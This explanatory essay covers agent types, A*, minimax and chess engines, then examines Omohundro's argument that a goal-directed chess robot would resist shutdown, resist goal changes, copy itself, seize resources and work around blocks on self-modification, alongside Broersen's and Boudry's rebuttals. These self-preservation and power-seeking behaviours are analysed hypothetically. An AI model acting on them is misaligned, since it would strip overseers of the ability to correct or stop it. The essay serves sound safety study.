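# Path-finding programs, game-playing programs and learning agents: where safety risks come from

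## Agents and the textbook's five kinds

A path-finding program, such as a car's navigation software, works out a route from one place to another. A game-playing program chooses moves in a game such as chess or draughts. Both pursue a goal in the plain sense that what they do tends to lead to arrival or victory from many starting points and around many obstacles.

The Stockfish project describes version 18 of its free chess engine as stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. On the best hardware, the engine can examine more than 500 million positions a second. For version 19, the project measured a further gain of up to 44 points on the Elo scale, the rating system of competitive chess. People who study AI safety fear that a capable system with a goal might resist shutdown, or seize money and computers, because a system that is still running and well supplied is more likely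 to reach its goal. Why does a chess engine that pursues victory so strongly give no grounds for that fear? Does learning make the difference, as a common answer holds, or do other properties of a system matter more?

### What counts as an agent

Russell and Norvig (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook used at more than 1,400 schools, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. An actuator is whatever does the acting, such as a wheel, a loudspeaker or a command that writes a file. The definition is very broad. The George Mason University lecture slides *Intelligent Agents* count thermostats as agents, alongside robots and humans. Russell and Norvig concede that one could even describe a pocket calculator as an agent that displays 4 when given "2 + 2 =", but they add that this would hardly help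 anyone understand the calculator. They use the word as a tool for analysing systems, not to separate agents from everything else, so we claim very little about a chess engine by calling it an agent.

The phrase "AI agent" has recently taken on a stricter meaning. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) uses it to mean systems that persist over time, decide for themselves when to act, pursue goals, and work in environments that nobody could describe completely in advance. He still accepts the classical definition, which, unlike the newer one, covers a route planner.

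A few more terms come with it. A percept is what the sensors deliver at one moment, and an action is what the agent does in response. The environment is, in practice, the part of the world that affects the percepts and that the actions affect. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. The textbook's most general version of such a rule, the agent function, takes the whole history of percepts as its input:

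f : P\* → A

Here P\* stands for the set of all possible percept histories and A for the set of actions.

A performance measure defines how well an agent does by scoring the sequence of states its environment passes through. Russell and Norvig write that machines have no desires of their own, so the measure exists at first in the mind of the designer or the user, and the designer can get it wrong. If a cleaning robot is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, its best strategy is to clean the floor, tip the dirt out and clean the floor again. Giving it a point for every clean square at every moment comes closer to what the owner wants.

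Goals and utilities both put something like this standard inside the agent. A goal divides situations into those that count as success and those that don't. A utility function gives each situation a number, so the agent can compare two successes, or weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. The function is in effect an internal copy of the performance measure, and an agent that maximises it does well by the outside standard only if the copy is accurate.

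A table with one row for each percept history could in principle represent any agent function. For chess, the table would need at least 10^150 rows, while the observable universe holds fewer than 10^80 atoms. Designers therefore need a compact program that makes the same choices, and the kinds of agent described below are kinds of program.

### One delivery robot, designed four times

Suppose that a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines from its pharmacy to the wards.

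The most basic design is a **simple reflex agent**. The robot follows a painted line and chooses each action by applying a few rules to what its camera shows at that moment. It stops if something is ahead, turns left if the line bends left, and unloads if the floor is green. It keeps no record of the past. This works as long as the current percept contains everything the decision requires. Russell and Norvig use a toy vacuum cleaner to show how easily it fails. Their cleaner moves between two squares, A on the left and B on the right. Without a location sensor, it can't tell which square it is on. If it starts on A and follows the rule "if clean, move left", it pushes against the wall forever. Choosing left or right by coin flip would free it in two steps on average. The hospital robot has the same problem wherever two junctions look alike but require different turns.

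A **model-based reflex agent** keeps an internal state, which is a record of the parts of the world its sensors do not currently show. To update this record, the program needs a transition model, which covers the effects of the robot's own movements and the changes that happen without it, such as lift doors that close after ten seconds. It also needs a sensor model, which relates states of the world to percepts. For example, a blurred patch in the image may mean a wet lens rather than an obstacle. This second robot can tell the second junction from the first because it has already counted one, and it can allow for a trolley that has just disappeared behind a pillar. However, it still acts on fixed rules that somebody wrote for one particular ward.

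The third design, the **goal-based agent**, stores the destination as a separate item in the program. It uses its transition model to predict where various sequences of moves would lead, then carries out one that ends at the goal. A nurse can enter ward 7 as the destination today and ward 9 tomorrow without anyone rewriting a rule. If a fire door is shut and the model includes that fact, the same procedure finds another route. Russell and Norvig regard this as fundamentally different from following condition–action rules, because the choice depends on predictions about the future. Each decision also takes more computation.

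What the third robot lacks is any ground for preferring one successful route to another. Say that the short corridor to ward 7 takes 4 minutes when its fire door is open and 12 when the door is shut and the robot has to turn back, while the way round the courtyard always takes 6. Both end at ward 7. A **utility-based agent** chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

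EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

The sum runs over every state s that action a might produce. Suppose utility is minus the number of minutes the trip takes. If the door is open seven times in ten, the corridor takes 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4 minutes on average, so the robot goes round the courtyard. At eight times in ten, the average falls to 5.6 minutes and the robot takes the corridor. The robot can use the same calculation to weigh speed against battery charge or the risk of bumping into a patient, provided someone has put a number on how bad a bump is.

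### Learning is not a fifth rung

Russell and Norvig state that a designer can build any of these four basic kinds of agent with or without learning, but many courses list the learning agent as a fifth kind. Platt, in *Agents*, a set of lecture slides from Northeastern University, puts "Learning Agent" directly after the utility-based agent, under the same heading of types. Weeger (2024), in *Agent Types*, asks students to explain the differences between reflex, model-based, goal-based, utility-based and learning agents. A student who meets the list in that form is likely to misread learning as a final stage that an agent reaches after it has goals and utilities.

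The textbook's learning agent has four parts. The performance element is the whole of what has been called "the agent" so far, which in the hospital example is any one of the four robots. The critic judges how well the robot is doing, and the learning element uses that feedback to change the performance element. The problem generator suggests actions that look second-best but may yield useful information, such as crossing the courtyard in the rain to find out how far the wheels skid.

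The critic judges the agent by a performance standard, which Russell and Norvig insist must be fixed and thought of as outside the agent. The first reason is that percepts don't indicate how well the agent is doing. A chess program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but nothing in the position shows that checkmate is good. The second is that an agent that controlled its own standard could change it to fit whatever the agent already does. In the hospital, the standard might be a penalty for every minute of delay and a much larger one for every collision, which the robot receives as a number after each trip. This number is a reward, and reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that trains agents on rewards.

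On this account the designer decides first what sort of performance element the agent is to have, and only then how it might learn. Each of the four robots has something that the hospital's engineers could write by hand or leave to training:

| Kind of robot | Written by hand | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | A rule that stops the wheels when the bumper touches something | Which camera images should stop the wheels |
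| Model-based reflex | A fixed figure for braking distance | Braking distance on dry and wet floors, from experience |
| Goal-based | A floor plan from the architect | A floor plan pieced together from earlier trips |
| Utility-based | A penalty for jolting the load, set by an engineer | A penalty inferred from nurses' complaints |

The entries in the last column differ in the feedback they need. A robot can improve its braking figures or its floor plan by comparing what it predicted with what then happened, without using the performance standard. To learn a reflex rule or a utility function, it needs information from the standard. Russell and Norvig give the example of an automated taxi whose shaken passengers leave no tip. The taxi can learn from this to drive gently only if the standard counts a lost tip against it.

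So saying that a system learns doesn't specify what it learns. A robot that learns only the floor plan still heads for the ward that the nurse entered as its destination, but a robot that learns its utility function may come to rank outcomes in an order that nobody at the hospital chose. Anyone who holds that learning is what makes goal-directed programs dangerous has to say which kind of learning they mean. There are also agents, which Russell and Norvig call model-free, that learn which action is best in a given situation without learning how that action changes the environment.

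### Where route planners and chess engines fit

Path-finding and game-playing programs belong with the third and fourth robots. They are goal-based or utility-based agents that search, using a model to examine possible actions and their consequences before acting. A* is a standard search method for routes, and minimax is a standard one for two-player games. In Weeger's routing example, a planner whose only criterion is arrival is goal-based, while one that also weighs time, money and scenery is utility-based. A chess program is usually utility-based because it must rank a draw above a loss, although people loosely say that its goal is to win.

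These tasks are unusually easy to design for. Chess and shortest-path problems come with their objective built in, as Russell and Norvig point out, but driving does not. A car strictly instructed to avoid all risk of injury would have to stay in the garage, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of arriving on time. Chess also has known rules, a finite number of positions and a board that is fully visible, whereas a taxi driver sees only part of the street and shares it with other drivers whose behaviour nobody can predict exactly.

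Route planners and chess engines are also narrow, meaning that each works on only one kind of problem. A narrow system can still be strong; no human can match Stockfish at chess. It can also learn. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which he described in 1959 and which Russell and Norvig cite as an early learning agent, improved with experience but still only played draughts. A system can also be broad without learning while it is in use. Foster notes that a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, is a fixed function during use. In his account, older agent systems reasoned flexibly only within narrow domains, and foundation models have removed that limit.

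Russell and Norvig's classification is meant for people who design agents, and the right design depends on the environment. The classification does not rank agents by performance. For example, their vacuum cleaner with a working location sensor is a simple reflex agent, yet no agent of any kind has a higher expected score when the scoring rule awards one point per clean square per time step. If the rule also deducts a point for every move, the same program does badly because it keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean.

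The classification does not rank programs by danger either. A reflex rule that opens a floodgate at the wrong moment can drown people, while the worst a utility-based draughts program can do is lose a game. The four kinds differ in how a program chooses its actions, but the difference in danger between these two examples comes from what the actions affect. Russell and Norvig record that separately, in the description of the task environment, which lists the performance measure, the surroundings, the actuators and the sensors. Their own warning about harm concerns the performance measure. They write that a system deployed with the wrong objective will have bad consequences, and that the more intelligent the system, the worse the consequences.

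## How path-finding and game-playing programs choose a move

A search program, such as a route planner or a chess engine, chooses moves to solve a problem that people have defined in advance.

### What a search problem consists of

In this example, a robot moves on a grid four cells wide and three high, where (x,y) means column x from the left and row y from the bottom. It starts at (1,2) and has to reach (4,2), moving one cell at a time up, down, left or right. Walls fill (3,2) and (3,3), so it can't go straight across.

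| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 3 | | | wall | |
| y = 2 | start | | wall | goal |
| y = 1 | | | | |

According to artint.info's *3.2 State Spaces*, part of an online AI textbook, a search problem consists of a set of states, a start state, the actions available in each state, a function that gives the next state for each action, a goal test, and a standard for judging solutions, which is often the total cost of the steps. The function is the program's model. In a car's navigation software, these parts come from several hands:

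| Part | In the grid | In the car | Who supplies it for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | The ten open cells | Junctions and addresses | Programmers decide what a state records; a mapping company fills in the places |
| Start | (1,2) | The car's position | A satellite receiver |
| Actions | Up, down, left, right | Taking a road out of a junction | Programmers |
| Model | A move leads to the next cell unless a wall or the edge is in the way | Where each road leads | The mapping company |
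| Goal test | Is this cell (4,2)? | Is this the address? | The driver |
| Step costs | 1 per move | Minutes per stretch of road | Programmers, from speed limits and traffic reports |

The driver enters a destination and perhaps a preference for the shortest or fastest route. Other people have decided nearly everything else before the trip starts, and the search adds nothing to those decisions.

A state must hold enough information for the program to predict the effect of an action and recognise the goal. In the grid, the robot's position is enough. The textbook also describes a video game on a larger grid, in which the player has to collect four coins. Each step burns one unit of fuel from a tank that holds 20. Position alone is not enough in this game, because a move that works with fuel fails without it. A state therefore consists of the player's position, the fuel level and whether each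 coin has been collected, which makes 21 × 16 = 336 combinations of fuel level and coins for every cell. A planner that searches these states will detour to the fuel station whenever it can't collect the coins otherwise. If the designer left fuel out of the state, the same planner would never plan a trip to refuel, however low the fuel was.

Designers deliberately leave out many details. The states in the textbook's delivery robot example don't include the robot's battery level, whether the parcels are fragile or the colour of the floor, so the designer is treating these as irrelevant to the task. Basic search also assumes that the program has a perfect model of the state space and of every action's effects, and can always identify its current state.

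### A* on the grid

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced A* (pronounced "A star") in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). It finds a best route, meaning one with the lowest total distance, time or other chosen measure. They wanted to combine two approaches. Mathematicians had methods that always found the best route, but paid little attention to how much computing these needed. Programmers working on problem-solving used special knowledge to reduce the computing, generally without guaranteeing the best result.

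A* gives every state n that it reaches a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route to n that the program has found so far, and h(n) is the heuristic, an estimate of the cost that remains from n to the goal. Their sum estimates the cost of a whole trip that passes through n. The program keeps a list of "open" states, which it has reached but not yet explored, and works as follows:

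1. Put the start on the open list and calculate its f.
2. Select the open state with the lowest f.
3. If that state is the goal, stop and trace the route back to the start.
4. Otherwise close the state and use the model to find its neighbours. Calculate f for each neighbour and put it on the open list, unless the program has already reached it by a route at least as cheap. Return to step 2.

The program stores a pointer from each state to the state it came from so that it can trace the route back. Expanding a state means carrying out step 4 on it.

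For the grid, let h be the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. At the start this is 3. When several cells tie for the lowest f, let the program take the one with the larger g, and if they still tie, the one with the lower y. The run then looks like this:

| Selected | g | h | f | Cells it adds to the open list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 0 | 3 | 3 | (2,2) with f = 3; (1,1) and (1,3) with f = 5 |
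| (2,2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | (2,1) and (2,3) with f = 5 |
| (2,1) | 2 | 3 | 5 | (3,1) with f = 5 |
| (3,1) | 3 | 2 | 5 | (4,1) with f = 5 |
| (4,1) | 4 | 1 | 5 | (4,2) with f = 5 |
| (4,2) | 5 | 0 | 5 | None: this is the goal |

The first two selections head straight for the goal because h does not account for the wall. At (2,2), the model has no move to the right. Every open cell now has an f of 5, so no route can be shorter than 5 moves. The tie-break on g leaves (2,1) and (2,3), and the tie-break on y picks (2,1), which happens to lead round the wall. If the program had preferred the higher y, it would have tried (2,3), found nothing new there and returned to (2,1). This would have wasted one expansion, but the route would still have been 5 moves long.

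The heuristic reduces the number of cells the program has to search. With h set to 0 everywhere, the program selects cells only by their distance from the start and goes through nine of the ten open cells before it stops, compared with six in the run above. Hart and colleagues compare this setting to assuming that roads can run through "hyperspace", so that any city might be next door to any other. On a real road map, the heuristic can save much more work, because whole regions in the wrong direction have an f too high for the program ever to explore them.

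### Why the route is the cheapest

A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. artint.info's *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search* explains that designers usually obtain one by dropping some of the problem's restrictions and using the cost of the easier problem's solution. The grid heuristic is the exact length of the trip in a grid without walls, and adding walls can't shorten the trip. To estimate driving time, a designer can divide the straight-line distance by the top speed.

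With an admissible heuristic, A* always returns a lowest-cost route if any route exists. The proof is by contradiction. Let C be the cost of a lowest-cost route, and suppose the program stopped at the goal with a route of higher cost D. Since h is 0 at the goal, the goal's f value was D when the program selected it.

Now follow a cheapest route from the start, and let n be the first state on it that the program has not yet closed at its lowest possible cost. The program did close the state just before n at its lowest cost, and in expanding that state it put n on the open list with the correct g. Because h doesn't overestimate,

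f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + the true remaining cost = C < D

So n was open with a lower f than the goal. The program always selects the open node with the lowest f, so it would have selected n before the goal, which contradicts the supposition.

To guarantee that the program stops, each state must have a limited number of neighbours, and each step must cost at least some fixed positive amount. Without a minimum step cost, the program could keep adding steps that cost 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the total would never reach 1.

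The guarantee depends on h never overestimating the remaining distance. Suppose that two roads lead to the goal, 5 and 6 kilometres long, and that 3 kilometres along the shorter one the heuristic gives 4 kilometres to go when the true distance is 2. That point gets an f of 7, which is more than the length of the longer road, so the program may reach the goal by the longer road and stop before exploring the rest of the shorter one. Hart and colleagues accept this risk when they suggest using the horizontal plus the vertical distance on road maps too, where a diagonal road can make it an overestimate. Their reason is that the program will often do less work and usually still finds the best route.

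They also proved that no other method that guarantees a lowest-cost path from the same information expands fewer states than A*, apart from the effect of ties. This result requires the heuristic to be consistent, meaning that a step never lowers the estimate by more than the step costs. In the grid, each move changes h by exactly 1, so the condition holds.

All of this applies only to the problem as stated. If builders have stacked bricks on (3,1) since the map was drawn, A* still returns the same five-move route. The proof that this is the lowest-cost route on the map still holds, but the robot stops at the bricks. If the builders have instead knocked down the wall at (3,2), a three-move route exists, but the program still takes the longer one. Hart and colleagues treat how to choose states and costs that reflect the real domain as beyond the scope of their paper, and they say the investigator's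 first responsibility is to check that the model is adequate for the purpose.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

In a two-player game, the opponent chooses every second move and wants the opposite result, so a fixed sequence of moves is no longer a solution. The program needs a first move that works against any reply. *Adversarial Search*, a set of lecture slides by Moretti at Spelman College, describes the usual approach, which is to assume that the opponent plays optimally, the worst case for the program.

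Minimax applies that assumption to a tree of possible continuations. Suppose the program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The four resulting positions are the leaves of the tree, and each has a score, where higher is better for the program. The scores are 3 and 5 after A, and 2 and 9 after B. The opponent will pick the lower score each time, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. The program chooses the move with the higher value, A, which guarantees a score of at least 3. Playing B would yield 9 only if the opponent blundered.

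In a deeper tree, the program does the same calculation from the bottom up, taking the minimum value where the opponent moves and the maximum where the program moves.

The program didn't need to look at all four leaves. After calculating that A is worth 3, it turns to B and finds the leaf with 2. The opponent can now hold B to 2 or less, so B is worse than A whatever the last leaf contains. Alpha-beta pruning is minimax with this shortcut. Alpha is the best score the program is already guaranteed, here 3, and beta is the lowest score the opponent can already hold it to. When a branch can no longer produce a result between the two, the program abandons it. artint.info's *14.3 Solving Perfect Information Games* points out, for a larger example, that the argument doesn't depend on the values of the skipped leaves or the size of the skipped subtrees. The program would choose the same move even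 if a million further positions replaced the 9.

The number of leaves the shortcut skips depends on the order of the search. If the program had looked at B first, it would have had to examine all four leaves. Chess engines therefore try the most promising moves first. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. At that rate, two moves by each side give 30^4, or 810,000, leaves. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta examines only 1,799 of them.

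### Scoring unfinished games

In principle, a program could follow every line of chess to the end and score each final position as a win, a draw or a loss. But Shannon calculated that a typical game of 40 moves by each side leads to about 10^120 variations.

Today's chess engines still cannot come close to examining every possible variation. The strongest is probably Stockfish, which beat Reckless by 41 wins to 23, with 36 draws, in a computer championship that ran from January to April 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish can examine about 500 million positions a second. Even if it could examine that many complete variations a second, it would need more than 10^103 years to examine them all.

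A chess program therefore stops after some number of moves and uses an evaluation function to estimate how good the position is. Shannon's example adds up points for each side and subtracts Black's total from White's. A king is worth 200 points, a queen 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are weak, so each one lowers its side's total by 0.5. Each legal move available to a side adds 0.1. If White is a rook ahead and two pawns behind, has six more legal moves and is otherwise level, the position scores 5 − 2 + 0.6 = 3.6 in White's favour. Checkmate counts as losing the king, which is worth more than everything else on the board combined.

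Shannon describes the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 as his own rough estimates and warns that a counterexample probably exists for any principle of this kind. The formula is also misleading in the middle of an exchange. When White takes Black's queen, White is nine points ahead until Black takes White's queen. Shannon proposes continuing the search until the position is quiet and only then applying the formula.

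The search treats these estimates exactly as it would treat real results. Except where its search reaches the end of the game, a chess program described as trying to win is choosing a move that leads to the highest evaluation some moves ahead, assuming the opponent makes the replies that are worst for the program. If the evaluation function overrates an advanced pawn, the program will give up something useful to keep one.

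SPEC's *706.stockfish_r* describes a processor speed test based on Stockfish 15, a modern engine that combines these methods. The engine runs an alpha-beta search to a set depth, following interesting lines further and cutting doubtful ones short. It outputs the best line of play for both sides and a score in hundredths of a pawn. Current versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a neural network whose weights come from training rather than a programmer's estimates.

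Monte Carlo tree search can do without an evaluation function. The program simulates many games from the current position and counts how often each move led to a win. In each simulation it first moves down through the positions it has already stored, then adds a new one, plays on from there to the end of the game (with random moves, in the simplest version) and credits the result to every stored position along the way. At each stored position, a common rule selects the move with the highest value of

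w/n + c · √(ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins in n simulations of that move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. With c at 1.4, a move with 36 wins in 60 simulations scores 0.97 and a move with 5 wins in 10 scores 1.41, so the next simulation goes to the second. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move that it has simulated most often. The simulated games obey the rules of chess and consist of chess positions, just as in minimax.

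### What the program has no state for

Shannon lists what a chess position must include: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. Each item is included because a rule depends on it. For example, a king that has moved can no longer castle, and a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

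Stockfish receives this information as a line of text. One of the positions in SPEC's test is

`5k2/8/5pK1/3B1P1P/3n4/8/3b4/8 b - - 0 67`

The first block places eight pieces on the board. The b means Black is to move, the dashes rule out castling and en passant captures, and the numbers are the 50-move rule counter and the current move number. The position comes from the 2018 world championship match in London. According to SPEC's description, Magnus Carlsen had just blundered and his opponent, Fabiano Caruana, missed the win. The line of text doesn't include the players, the championship or the city, so the engine would analyse the position in the same way if two beginners had reached it.

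The position also leaves out the computer that the engine runs on. No move in the model adds memory or takes over a second processor, so the search can't compare a line of play that does so with one that doesn't. Hardware settings lie outside the tree that the engine searches. Stockfish 19 detects the processor's features and runs the code that suits it best, and SPEC's operators fix the amount of memory before each run.

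The model also leaves out the operators, meaning whoever started the program and can read its output. It includes an opponent, but only as a source of legal replies, which the search picks using the same scores with the preference reversed. It has no off switch either, so a line of play can end in checkmate or a draw, but not because somebody closed the program. The grid planner's model is even simpler, with ten cells as its states and four directions as its actions.

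The search also leaves out the next game. Every branch ends no later than the current game does, and the score depends only on positions within that game. A human player may offer an early draw to save energy for tomorrow's round. The engine can't plan to give up half a point today for a better chance tomorrow, because its search doesn't include tomorrow's game.

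## Would a chess program resist being switched off?

A chess engine already has instrumental goals, which are goals an agent pursues because they help it reach another goal. Suppose an engine moves a rook to an open column because its search has found that the move leads to checkmate. The engine chose that column as a step towards winning, without any programmer having written a rule about it. Staying switched on would also help the engine win, since it cannot make moves without power. One might therefore expect it to protect its power supply for the same reason that it moves the rook.

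### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would resist being switched off. When the paper came out in a conference volume, Omohundro (2008) opened it with a chess-playing robot and claimed that the robot would be dangerous unless people designed it very carefully. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute lecture, Omohundro (2009) said the robot would stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, and compared it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

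The argument about unplugging has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The robot acts in the world towards a goal, which is to play as much good chess as it can.
2. It can foresee the effects of its actions, including the effects on itself.
3. If somebody switches it off, it plays no more chess.
4. So it acts to stay on.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) summarizes all this in a single conditional sentence, which Omohundro says his nine-year-old nephew easily explains to friends.

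*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives a more technical version of the argument, using expected utility. A future in which the robot is unplugged contains no more wins, so it has very low utility. A robot that maximises expected utility will therefore choose actions that make that future less likely, even if it has no fear of death and no rule about plugs. As an invented example, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, but sees a one in five chance that an engineer will unplug it for good today. Hiding until tomorrow would avoid that risk but mean 3 fewer wins. Staying where it is gives 800 wins on average and hiding gives 997, so the robot hides.

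Omohundro adds that if the robot expects the engineer to keep trying to switch it off, it has a reason to stop the engineer permanently, because nothing in a utility function about chess counts against murder. The step from premise 3 to the conclusion therefore needs two further assumptions, that the robot has an action available that would keep it on and that nothing else in its goal outweighs the benefit of doing so. Omohundro allows for the second assumption by calling such tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

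The other drives follow from the same form of argument. More computing power helps the robot play better, and so does money, which buys chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to copy itself, because copies can play additional games, and to make its search algorithm more efficient, because that improves every later game. The robot would resist having its goal changed to include draughts, because it would then play less chess. It would not object once its goal had changed, but it judges the change beforehand by its current goal.

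The argument doesn't apply to every goal. A system whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to stay on, although Omohundro considers such goals perverse and irrelevant to most real systems. The exact wording of a goal can also matter. Omohundro imagines a chess robot whose utility is the number in an internal register that counts its wins. The robot could raise the number directly and never play chess again, but it would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't raise the number without power.

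### What kind of robot the argument needs

Omohundro makes this claim only about sufficiently powerful intelligent systems, not about every program with a goal. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. It can be built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, but on his account it must be able to predict to some extent what its actions will lead to, and use those predictions when it decides what to do.

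If a system can improve itself by changing its own software or hardware, each change affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm would help a chess program in every later game, but a mistake that altered its goal would spoil them all. The system therefore has a strong reason to study itself in detail before it changes anything, and to make its goals explicit.

Omohundro also gives a reason to expect that such a system will pursue its goals consistently, even if its designers never wrote down a utility function. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using time and energy only to end up where it started. A theorem from economics shows that an agent can avoid such losses only if it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Rivals may never find a particular weakness in an agent, but an agent that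 inspects its own design can look for all of them. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems will tend to become utility-based agents, however they were first designed.

Stockfish meets none of these conditions. It selects chess moves, its model covers only the board and the rules, and its developers decide what goes into the next version. Read strictly, Omohundro's argument does not apply to it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a formal version of the argument. It also starts from an agent that picks the best of all the strategies feasible in its universe, far more than a chess engine can consider.

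Omohundro told his audience that his argument applied to all the systems they had discussed at the conference, given enough learning and self-improvement, and he chose chess as his example because it sounds harmless. A listener could easily conclude from this that an ordinary chess program becomes dangerous when it gets a faster computer.

### Broersen on the limits of the search space

Jan Broersen criticized that idea in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post for the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University. He reads Omohundro as saying that we should fear even simple chess algorithms, and he makes two objections.

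The first is that existing programs have no goals. People write the algorithm and define the space it searches, and the goal of winning belongs to them. In his view, neural networks and evolutionary methods don't change this, because they are just other ways of finding good strategies within the same space. This denies premise 1, but Broersen's case doesn't depend on it, and he accepts that designers may find it useful to talk as if a program had goals. That concession is enough for Omohundro's argument, which requires only that the robot reliably select actions that lead to more chess.

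Broersen's main objection is that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space for which its designers defined it. For a chess program, that space is the game of chess. He considers it impossible by definition for the program to start pursuing victory outside the game, however much computing power it has. On this view, premise 2 is false for chess programs, because the only effects they can foresee are chess positions. Premise 3 also becomes irrelevant. Switching off the computer does mean no more chess, but the program has no state that represents a switched-off computer, so it can't rank that outcome below any other.

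A chess engine with a thousand times as much computing power could look further ahead, but it would still examine only chess positions.

Broersen thinks that bringing in a program whose search space extends beyond the game begs the question, but he concedes that such a program would find the tactics Omohundro describes. He gives the example of a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, and writes that if we teach it chess, we should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

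This concession covers most of what Omohundro wanted to establish. His robot acts in the world by definition, so it is much more like the drone than like Stockfish. The two men agree, in effect, that a program confined to chess positions won't resist being switched off and that a system able to plan over the wider world might. They disagree about which of these should be called a "chess program" and whether anyone is likely to build the second.

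Broersen doubted that a completely general search space could be manageable, because it would have to be infinite along many dimensions, such as concepts, time and experiences. This doubt applies best when designers list states and actions by hand, as they do for a route planner but not for a foundation model.

### Boudry on goals that end with the game

The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in a 2026 essay for Human Progress that a chess program chooses moves that maximise its chances of victory, but that its goal doesn't persist across situations as a human goal does. The goal is confined to one game or even one move. No engine resists when somebody switches it off just before it delivers checkmate.

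Boudry thinks people expect otherwise because, until recently, every goal-directed agent they knew was a product of evolution. Natural selection favors survival and reproduction, so almost everything an animal pursues depends on staying alive. Designers select AI systems for other traits, much as breeders select domestic animals for tameness. He accepts that this would change if AI systems competed in an unsupervised struggle for survival, or escaped human control and began to replicate.

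His essay also proposes that designers make goals conditional and time-limited, so that a system pursues its task "only while you are running" and always subject to further instructions. They might add a clause that sets the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown or reprogramming.

Boudry thus denies premise 1 as Omohundro states it. The goal of playing as much good chess as possible has no end date, whereas a real engine has only the current game to win. Boudry's conditional wording would also weaken premise 3. If the goal applies only while the program is running, being off still means no chess, but it no longer counts as a failure.

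A goal limited to one game can still give a chess engine a reason to resist being switched off. An engine that loses power one move before checkmate fails to win that game, so if it could foresee the power cut and prevent it, its goal would be reason enough to do so. According to Broersen, real engines don't resist because they can do neither. Limiting the goal to one game does reduce what the engine stands to lose, and it removes any reason to stay on once the game is over.

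The discussion of the essay in the Human Progress newsletter includes an apparent counterexample to Omohundro, an intelligent drone instructed to find its target and blow itself up. The drone has no lasting interest in survival, but it can't reach the target if somebody disables it on the way, so until it arrives it has the same reason to stay on as the chess robot. An article in Scientific American makes this kind of argument about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which would have an incentive to disable its own off switch. That incentive comes from the errand and would end with it. The drone does show that self-preservation can be purely instrumental, neither permanent nor valued for its own sake.

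### What Omohundro's side answers

Omohundro answered the objection from evolution in 2016, long before Boudry's essay. He said the drives apply to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. These examples don't settle the matter, because hives and bacteria evolved, and committees and companies are made up of people, who also evolved. His stronger point is that evolution isn't among the argument's premises. The premises concern a goal, foresight and the consequences of being switched off, and if they are true of a system, its origin makes no difference.

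Omohundro also expected designers to propose restrictions, such as blocking the system's access to its own code. He says that if changing the code would serve the system's goals, it will try to find a way around the block. If designers give the system a revulsion to modifying itself, it might build a second program to carry out the changed computation for it.

Omohundro's reply applies only to a system that already satisfies premise 2. To treat a barrier as a problem, a program has to represent the barrier and what lies beyond it. A chess engine can't look for a way round the operating system's restrictions, because the chess positions it searches don't include the operating system. The reply therefore gives Boudry a reason to worry about clauses added to a powerful general planner, but it doesn't answer Broersen's objection about real chess programs.

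*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a later paper from the same side, explains why people might build the more dangerous kind of system anyway. It describes winning at chess as a combination of a constraint (the legal moves) and an outcome (checkmate). Some other tasks are hard to constrain this way. People can say what it would mean to cure cancer, but they can't list the steps or predict the obstacles. A system that can find a cure must work out new strategies as it goes, with success defined mainly by the result. Designers can still add constraints, but simple ones tend to have loopholes. For example, a system banned from making false statements can still mislead people by telling them only part of the truth.

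The argument allows for good constraints, and for capable systems that don't pursue their outcomes by any means necessary. It is an objection to Boudry's confidence that a designer can simply decide to keep every goal as limited as a chess engine's. The limits don't make a chess engine any worse at winning, because everything it needs to win is on the board. But a cancer research system that could consider only the steps its designers had listed would be much less useful. Neither side offers evidence on how much usefulness people would give up for safety, which is an empirical question.

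### A stop button on the grid

The 4-by-3 grid is small enough to show exactly when a planner starts to avoid being stopped. The following example is invented, not a published experiment.

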